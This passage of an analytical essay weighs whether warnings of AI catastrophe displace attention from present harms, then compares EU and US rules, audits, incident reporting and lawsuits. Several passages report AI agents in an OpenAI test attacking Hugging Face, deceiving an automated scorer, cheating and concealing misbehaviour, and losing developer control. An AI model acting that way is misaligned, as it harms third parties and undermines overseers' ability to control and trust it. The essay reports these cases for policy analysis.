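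Bengio disagreed with the critics, writing in June 2023 that media interest in existential risk was speeding up political discussion of AI regulation, and that this was helping efforts to address present harms more than anything before it. As evidence, he cited recent statements by Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak, then the leaders of the United States and the United Kingdom. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) likewise argued that warnings about catastrophe were no reason to stop talking about present harms.

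Bengio accepts part of the critics' argument about power. He says measures against catastrophe must not add to the control a few companies already have.

### Public attention

The best evidence on public attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, using different participants each time. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

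Each experiment had four groups. One read five news headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a short introduction. Another read about present harms, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up probability and severity, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third, they used all three questions.

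The table shows the effect of the headlines about existential risk. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
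|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
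| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. That concern rose in the first experiment. People also thought that present harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing present harms, though they rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

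One result favours the critics. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. The drop did not recur in the larger third experiment, so it may have been due to chance. But the third experiment included no Britons and asked each person to rate every statement instead of one, and either change could have affected the result.

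Hoes and Gilardi state their conclusion more carefully in the text than in the title, reporting no consistent evidence that existential risk narratives "systematically distract" people. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false.

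The experiments measured responses to five headlines, whereas the critics are concerned with years of coverage. The control group had also lived through more than a year of public warnings, so any lasting effect of those warnings would be present in every group. Participants could rate every risk highly, while an editor or a minister has to leave some out. The experiments also recorded whether people signed a petition and how they ranked different risks, but the test of the distraction argument uses the three kinds of rating.

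A later study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), did make people choose between messages about AI. It surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages at random and asked which was most and which was least likely to make the person act, for example by signing a petition.

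Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday concerns to build support for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. This is almost the reverse of what the critics describe, because in this case people worried about extinction plan to draw attention to present harms.

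The test ranks messages and does not measure whether concern about catastrophe displaces concern about present harms. A message can be a poor way to start a petition and still get wide press coverage or persuade a prime minister. The results also depended on the wording of individual messages, as one unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health.

Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the 2023 statement appeared but stayed very low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of a 16-year-old Californian, Adam Raine, who had confided in a chatbot. The public apparently paid too little attention to the extinction warnings for them to displace much else.

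Swoboda and colleagues also cite search data, in which interest in AI ethics held steady or grew after the warnings began. Several prominent critics, including Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender, gained Twitter followers faster during the surge of coverage in spring 2023. However, ChatGPT had raised interest in everything to do with AI, and nobody knows how much attention present harms would have received without the talk of extinction.

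### Money

Swoboda and colleagues restate the distraction argument as formal premises. For each supposed effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention away from present harms. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk and published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. His affiliation is a reason to check their examples closely, and some are better than others.

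Swoboda and colleagues make a strong case on investment in AI companies. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. ChatGPT gave investors a popular product to invest in, and it also alarmed people. Swoboda and colleagues add that investment could pay for work on both present and future risks, though they do not show that it did.

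Grants are a better test of whether work on present harms lost funding. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group another $1.33 million over three years. Ford's grants to Gebru's institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms but did not say over what period.

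These figures make a sudden collapse in funding unlikely. But foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so some of these decisions may reflect priorities from before the warnings. The figures also cover few recipients and end in 2023, and they would not show a slower shift.

Even complete spending figures could mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foundation spends $10 million a year on AI, all of it on present harms. After warnings of catastrophe, it spends $30 million, including $12 million on present harms. The share for present harms has fallen from 100% to 40%, but the amount has risen. Critics and defenders could both cite this foundation, and only an estimate of what it would have spent without the warnings could show who was right. If it would have spent $20 million on present harms, the warnings cost that work $8 million.

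### Access to policymakers

Swoboda and colleagues accept that technology executives are prominent in AI policy, but attribute this to the companies' wealth and existing power. Tobacco and energy executives also had great influence over the rules for their industries, while usually playing down the dangers of their products. Academics and civil society groups signed the extinction statement as well. Swoboda and colleagues also argue that warning of extinction would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because it gives politicians a reason to regulate.

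This convincingly explains why executives have access in general, but it does not show whether the topic of extinction gave them more. Executives can also welcome strict rules for systems far in the future while resisting rules for the products they sell now. Tech Won't Save Us' *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems*, a podcast interview with Gebru, discusses how AI companies have shaped regulation.

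The weakest examples in the paper concern how companies frame the debate. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and that the company took the feature offline, which shows that companies pay attention to present harms. But a company has to respond when a product embarrasses it. The more relevant evidence is what its lobbyists tell legislators, and the withdrawal of a faulty feature doesn't show that.

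Some groups have little say in decisions about AI. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* that AI disproportionately harms marginalised communities, who are also underrepresented in these decisions. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) reports that African governments and experts have had limited influence on international AI safety policy. Only 26.8% of the African states it measured showed any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability, and no country on the continent had a dedicated AI safety institute.

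These findings support the critics' complaint about who gets heard, but not their explanation that concern about catastrophe is the cause. African countries had little influence over technology policy long before governments discussed superintelligence. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* also recommends more safety work, including an African AI Safety Institute, and policy that puts the human rights of the most vulnerable people first.

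### Legislation and summits

The best evidence for Bengio's prediction is Biden's executive order on AI, which he issued in October 2023 and Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. It followed months of warnings about extinction, yet it dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues add that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Lawmakers there had time for present harms. But both examples are American and from 2023 and 2024, and neither shows what politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

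The critics' best example is the AI Safety Summit that Sunak's government held in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues compare this to climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave air pollution to others. The organisers' defence is reasonable if the other bodies do the work, but discrimination still got less of the world leaders' time at the summit.

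Domínguez Hernández and colleagues describe a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers document and the speculative risks that dominate policy discussion. They reviewed 167 papers, nearly all academic, and sorted the harms into 14 categories. Many of the papers dealt with bias and discrimination. The review is good evidence of what researchers worry about, but they did not analyse laws or summit documents in the same way, so they measured only the research side of the gap. For the policy side, they rely mainly on the British summit and the G7 countries' Hiroshima process on AI.

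A forum post, *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, scores how well governance documents cover different risks, with higher scores meaning better coverage. The scores are only weak evidence that concern about catastrophe displaces concern about present harms. Alignment and control had the highest average, 1.04, while risks to people and society had 0.35 and economic risks 0.30. But long-term and existential risk had 0.67, barely more than the 0.62 for risks to information.

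The post attributes the pattern to the tools available. AI companies already test models and publish reports on them, so rules requiring this are easy to write. Protecting workers from automation would take coordination among labour ministries, schools and welfare systems. If this is right, social and economic harms would receive little coverage even if nobody worried about extinction.

The definition of "safety" may also affect which harms get attention. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that people often define the field as mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems, and argues against a sharp boundary between those harms and others. If officials adopt the narrow definition, an AI safety institute may leave out discrimination even though no one decided that it matters less.

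### Data that could settle the question

Researchers could test the claim about money by classifying every major funder's AI grants by type of harm for each year, starting before 2023. For legislation, they could classify bills, hearings and agency staff assignments in the same way. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) already sorts American federal policy by category of risk, and repeating such a survey every year would show whether coverage of present harms rises or falls. Lists of witnesses and summit guests would show who gained access.

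Such records would show trends but not their causes. To investigate causes, researchers could compare funders or legislatures that took up existential risk with similar ones that did not, and examine the months after sudden bursts of coverage, such as the one in May 2023. Work on present harms should lag where existential risk received the most attention if displacement is real, but grow faster there if Bengio is right.

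The classification would need care, because a rule requiring companies to report incidents could cover both a discriminatory hiring tool and an agent that escapes its operators. Counting such a rule only as a measure against catastrophe would overstate displacement.

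## Rules and inspections that address both kinds of harm

In the FAQ, Bengio defends shared rules because he sees a "great overlap in the technical and political infrastructure", meaning regulation and oversight, needed to address unfair AI today and catastrophic AI later. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, had already argued that people worried about near-term and long-term problems could support the same policies without agreeing on the reasons. They took the idea from constitutional law, where such an arrangement is called an "incompletely theorized agreement". They also warned that policymakers may treat a quarrelling field as a set of interest groups, as may have happened to nanotechnology researchers in the early 2000s.

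Such an agreement is useful only if the same measures work against both kinds of harm. Two cases can test this. One is the hiring tool described earlier, which marks down women. The other is a frontier model that could help someone carry out a serious attack, for example by guiding a novice through making a dangerous virus.

### The laws that apply in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act covers both kinds of harm. It bans some uses of AI and places duties on "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software. Article 55 sets out separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which normally means models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The Act counts harm to fundamental rights as a systemic risk, along with harm to public health and security.

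Since February 2025, one of the bans has prohibited employers from using AI to infer the emotions of workers or job applicants, except for medical or safety reasons. Biased CV screening is not one of the banned practices, so the hiring tool falls under the high-risk rules.

In July 2026, the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the timetable for those rules. According to the National Law Review, the start date for AI used in employment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Hiring software already on the market by then will come under the rules only if its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

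American states have split the two cases between different laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal only with the most powerful models. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of the following:

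- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

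These definitions are much narrower than Bengio's idea of catastrophe. A hiring tool that unlawfully rejected a million women would not meet them, and neither would a model that helped someone steal an election. California's Civil Rights Department enforces employment discrimination rules that would cover the hiring tool. New York City regulates hiring software under Local Law 144.

| Rule | Case it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
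|---|---|---|
| AI Act ban on inferring emotions at work | Hiring tool, if it scores emotions | In force since February 2025 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk systems, including Article 27 | Hiring tool | Postponed to December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 73 on incident reports | Hiring tool | In force since August 2026, but depends on the postponed high-risk category |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Frontier model | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
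| SB 53 | Frontier model | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Frontier model | Starts in January 2027 |
| Local Law 144 | Hiring tool | Enforced since July 2023 |

European regulators can therefore already use the AI Act against the developer of the frontier model, but they must rely mainly on older discrimination and data protection law against the hiring tool. According to the preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would check those systems. Critics who think concern about catastrophe displaces present harms could still cite the delay as evidence. However, the same law sped up protection from another present harm by banning AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent,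 or child sexual abuse material. Those bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

### Impact assessment

An impact assessment is a written forecast of whom a system might harm and how. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires the organisation that uses a high-risk system to write one before first use. The organisation must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system could affect, the specific harms they face and how people will oversee the system. It must also explain what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on sale.

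A public hospital that bought the hiring tool would have to consider whether the tool might put women at a disadvantage, and the regulator could question a careless answer. A supermarket would have no such duty, nor would most other private employers. The law firm Freshfields explains that Article 27 covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

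Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a frontier model to assess and reduce systemic risks, including their sources. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, under which they must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Large-scale discrimination is not one of the four, but it could appear in the assessment because developers must also look for other systemic risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

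A weakness of both assessments is that the organisations writing them have an interest in using or selling the system. The hospital knows its applicants but may know little about how the software works, so it depends on the supplier's information. The developer understands its model well but cannot know who will use it after release. A regulator could use the same legal power to demand both assessments, but would need different experts to judge them.

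The Council of Europe's AI convention is the closest any treaty comes to Bengio's proposal. Countries began signing it in September 2024. It requires them to have measures for identifying, assessing and reducing AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to consider whether to ban some uses. It easily covers both kinds of harm, because discrimination and failure to protect life both violate human rights.

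However, the convention leaves governments a lot of freedom. It binds only those that ratify it. They must address risks from private companies but can choose how, and they can leave out activities that protect national security. The convention also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This limit on the exemption matters for frontier models because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test.

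### Testing before release

A simple test for the hiring tool compares how often it selects people from different groups. Suppose 200 men and 200 women with similar qualifications apply, and the tool recommends 60 men and 36 women for interview. The selection rates are 30% and 18%, so the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.6. A long-standing American rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so the employer should investigate.

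To run such a test for race or disability, a company needs personal data that European law normally protects. The European Union now allows developers and users of AI to process such data when they have no other way to find and correct bias. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. For companies outside the high-risk rules, this permission explicitly creates no duty to look for bias.

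Testers of the frontier model look for its most dangerous answer rather than its average one. Article 55 requires adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Testers might also compare how far novices get with a laboratory task with and without the model's help. Suppose the model refuses 999 out of 1,000 requests for help with a weapon. That error rate would be excellent for a hiring tool, but an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.999^1000).

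Disclosure rules for test results also need to differ between hiring tools and frontier models. Applicants benefit when an employer publishes the selection rates of its hiring tool, but a developer that published the exact requests that got past its model's safeguards would help attackers.

Sexual deepfakes have more in common with catastrophic misuse than discrimination does. The new EU ban on them covers systems that can foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The European Union lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abusive users. Developers use the same methods to stop a model from helping with weapons, and testers check them in both cases by trying to get around them. Deepfakes are better evidence for Bengio's overlap than the hiring tool, because someone seeking a deepfake,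 like someone seeking help with weapons, is deliberately trying to misuse the model.

None of these laws sets a general standard for acceptable risk. SB 53 requires developers to publish reports when they release new models, and large developers must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. But each developer chooses the level of risk at which it will act. If a developer chooses a poor level, the state can confirm that it followed its own plan, but SB 53 provides no standard for judging the plan inadequate.

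### Independent audit

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor check their automated hiring tools for bias every year. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer publishes a summary. Applicants can read it and complain to the city, which can fine the employer.

The law has been easy to avoid. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues reported that student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law, which applies only where a tool replaces or substantially assists a human decision. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools do this, so an employer whose audit looks bad can decide that its tool falls outside the law and publish nothing.

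The AI Act will not require an outside audit of most hiring software even after December 2027. Suppliers can check their own compliance and declare that they meet the rules.

Audits of frontier models also depend heavily on the developer. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. The stricter European code of practice calls for outside evaluation of models with systemic risk, with some exceptions. The European Commission can also evaluate models itself. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, depended on OpenAI's permission.

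The same basic rules could govern audits of a hiring tool and a frontier model. In both cases, the auditor needs access to the system and protection from dismissal for reporting bad results, and someone else should decide which systems need checking. But the audits require different skills, and few people could do both. A statistician with a spreadsheet of hiring decisions could audit the hiring tool in a few days, while an audit of the frontier model would require a team with expertise in biology and computer security, long access to the model and a secure place to work.

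### Incident reporting

The EU AI Act counts violations of fundamental rights as serious incidents, along with deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and disruption of critical infrastructure. *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to report such incidents to the national regulator. The provider normally has 15 days from learning of the incident, but only 10 if someone has died and two if there has been a widespread breach of the law or serious disruption of infrastructure.

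The provider must then investigate and correct the problem. It must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause before telling the regulator. The regulator has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the incident involves fundamental rights, the regulator also informs the public bodies that protect them, such as an equality commission. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) lists the aims as detecting risks early, holding companies accountable, acting quickly and building public trust.

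In principle, Bengio wants this kind of single procedure for both a biased decision and a fatal accident. But the Digital Omnibus delayed the rules that classify hiring software as high-risk until December 2027. It did not postpone Article 73, but that article applies only to high-risk systems. On a plain reading, the hiring tool's provider has nothing to report under Article 73 before then.

Discrimination is also hard to notice. A woman the tool rejects learns only that she did not get an interview. The pattern appears when someone compares thousands of decisions, which the employer may never do. A reporting duty therefore works here only if the company must also regularly test the hiring tool while it is in use. The victim of a cyberattack, by contrast, usually knows that something has happened, and in the Hugging Face case the victim was another technology company with its own security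 staff.

Article 55 requires the developer of the frontier model to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger. New York will require a report within 72 hours.

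SB 53 defines an incident so narrowly that even the Hugging Face attack may not qualify. Unauthorised access to a model's parameters and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the attack fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents did try to deceive an automated scorer during a test of hacking rather than deception, but lawyers could dispute whether that is the same as deceiving the developer.

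A high reporting threshold spares the state thousands of trivial reports, but it also keeps regulators from seeing early failures they could learn from. Companies do not reliably disclose these failures voluntarily. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

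Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, argue that no single organisation or country can see enough failures and near misses to identify every new risk. They want companies and governments to record evidence in comparable forms so that trusted organisations can combine it across countries while protecting privacy and trade secrets. A common form would suit basic facts in both cases, such as which model was involved, who was affected and when the company found out. It would also show whether the same model was involved in several apparently unrelated incidents. The evidence of what went wrong would still differ greatly, with selection rates for the hiring tool and records of commands and network traffic for the frontier model.

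### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees may know about a problem long before any regulator does. SB 53 bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

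The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who came across the same evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. So would someone who reported that the company's model was biased, since bias is not a catastrophic risk under the act. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

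The EU's approach fits Bengio's argument better. Since August 2026, its general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act, whatever harm they might cause, so a whistleblower at the company that makes the hiring tool would have the same basic protection as one at the frontier developer. The law protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees. The AI Office also runs a confidential channel for reports about general-purpose models.

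Whistleblower protection is the easiest rule to apply to both kinds of harm, because a ban on retaliation works the same way for any danger. It still depends on someone inside the organisation knowing about the problem. Staff at a frontier developer may see a failed safety test and understand what it means. But the engineers who build a hiring tool may never see the decisions employers make with it, and the employers' staff may not know how it ranks people. The authority that receives a report also needs someone who can understand it.

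### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, which gives it a reason to prevent it. Ordinary discrimination law already creates some liability for harm from hiring tools. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man sued the supplier of screening software that he said had unfairly rejected him. In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that the supplier had acted as an agent of the employers. In 2025, the judge let other applicants aged 40 and over join a claim of age discrimination. Court proceedings can also force a company to hand over data that no applicant could otherwise see.

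The EU's new product liability rules will help victims of an attack more than victims of discrimination. They explicitly treat software as a product and apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim will have to show that a defective product caused a listed kind of damage, but will not have to prove negligence. The list includes death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not discrimination.

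Victims of an AI-assisted attack who sued the developer would have to show that the model made a real difference, which could be difficult because the attacker might have found the same information elsewhere. A large enough attack could also cause more damage than the developer could pay for, and the threat of being sued for more than that would give it no further reason to be careful. SB 53 gives victims no new right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce its rules on developers, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

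### Lawsuits under consumer and safety law

American states have sued OpenAI without waiting for laws specific to AI. In June 2026, Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Fischer reports in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* that the state accuses them of knowingly releasing ChatGPT and marketing it aggressively while concealing serious risks. Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that eight more state attorneys general sued the company in October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

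States then made similar legal arguments about the Hugging Face attack. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that demanded answers from the company. California opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

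Bonta's first main claim is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he calls the company's safety promises deceptive because its models cheated, concealed their misbehaviour and attacked third parties. His second main claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights the public shares. States have used public nuisance law against makers of lead paint and opioids, with mixed results in court.

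OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI took misalignment seriously and, since the attack, had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals.

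The fines might be small. Xinhua reports that Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, and he has sued two OpenAI entities. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every person OpenAI misled. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. For a company of OpenAI's size, those orders would probably matter more than the fines.

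The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, is also investigating. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had subpoenaed the two companies by mid-October. The FTC reportedly asked for documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency was using its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

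These cases are the strongest practical evidence for Bengio's claim. Officials are using the same kind of law to address a chatbot that may have encouraged suicide and agents that attacked another firm's computers. In OpenAI's case, they are using it against the same company for both problems. A state can act without proving that either problem could lead to catastrophe. To prove deception, it has to show that the company misled people about safety. The same argument would work against a supplier that advertised its hiring tool as unbiased after its own tests had shown bias.

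Deception law could encourage companies to disclose less, because a company that promises nothing about safety is harder to sue for deception. SB 53 partly closes this gap for frontier models by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and banning materially false statements about them. Deception lawsuits also come after the harm, and courts have not yet ruled on the main claims in California's case.

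### One regulator for both cases

The Digital Omnibus moves the EU some way towards a single regulator. The AI Office already supervised general-purpose models. It now also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on one of its models, the AI Office would oversee both the tool and the model, but if a start-up built a similar tool on a model licensed from OpenAI, a national regulator would normally oversee the tool.

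The European Union has given its AI Office the same powers over all the systems it supervises, whether the office is looking for discrimination or for help with weapons. Inspectors can enter business premises in the EU, copy data, question staff, order access to an AI system and appoint outside experts. A company that refuses can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents from national regulators, so an equality commission could examine a hiring tool without repeating the whole investigation.

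The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, restrict access to it and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

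The agent incidents became the first test of these powers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office asked both companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to the incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act's duties apply mainly to models that companies have put on the EU market, whereas OpenAI was testing experimental models internally. If the law applies only from release, it could miss the stage at which a frontier model is most dangerous. The hiring tool does not raise this problem because it harms nobody until an employer uses it.

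Bengio is right about the political part of the overlap he describes. Both cases need a regulator with the power to demand documents, enter premises, protect informants and punish lies, and it would be wasteful to create these powers twice. He overstates the technical part if he means that the same tests and staff could do both jobs. The AI Office would need people who understand employment statistics and people who understand virology, and hiring more of one group would not help with the other's work. A combined regulator with a small budget might neglect one kind of case, so the two kinds of harm would again compete for resources, this time within one office. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office is promised adequate resources, but the EU's normal budget process determines the amount.

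California instead divides the work between agencies. Its Civil Rights Department already has experience with discrimination, and its Office of Emergency Services already has experience with disasters. But neither would necessarily notice if the same model caused problems in both fields. The attorney general can act on both kinds of harm, but usually does so after something has gone wrong.

Britain wants international agreement on some of the measures that address both kinds of harm. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and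 beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British AI law.

All of these principles could apply to both the hiring tool and the frontier model. But Burnham's main warning was about AI that improves itself without human direction, and G20 agreements are usually not legally binding. The compact could help a woman whom the hiring tool rejected only if its definition of an incident included discrimination and her government turned the compact into law.

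## Where the two kinds of harm need different measures

Some measures work against only one kind of harm. A company could repair the hiring tool that marks down women by removing prejudiced past decisions from its training data, then checking whether selection rates for men and women move closer together. This would not stop a frontier model from helping someone make a virus. To reduce that risk, the model's developer could remove detailed virology papers from its training data.

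Limits on computing power also don't cover the hiring tool. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide ban on training any model with more than 10^24 calculations. That is a tenth of the EU's usual threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 calculations. Software that ranks job applications can need far fewer, so employers could go on using a biased tool even under this limit.

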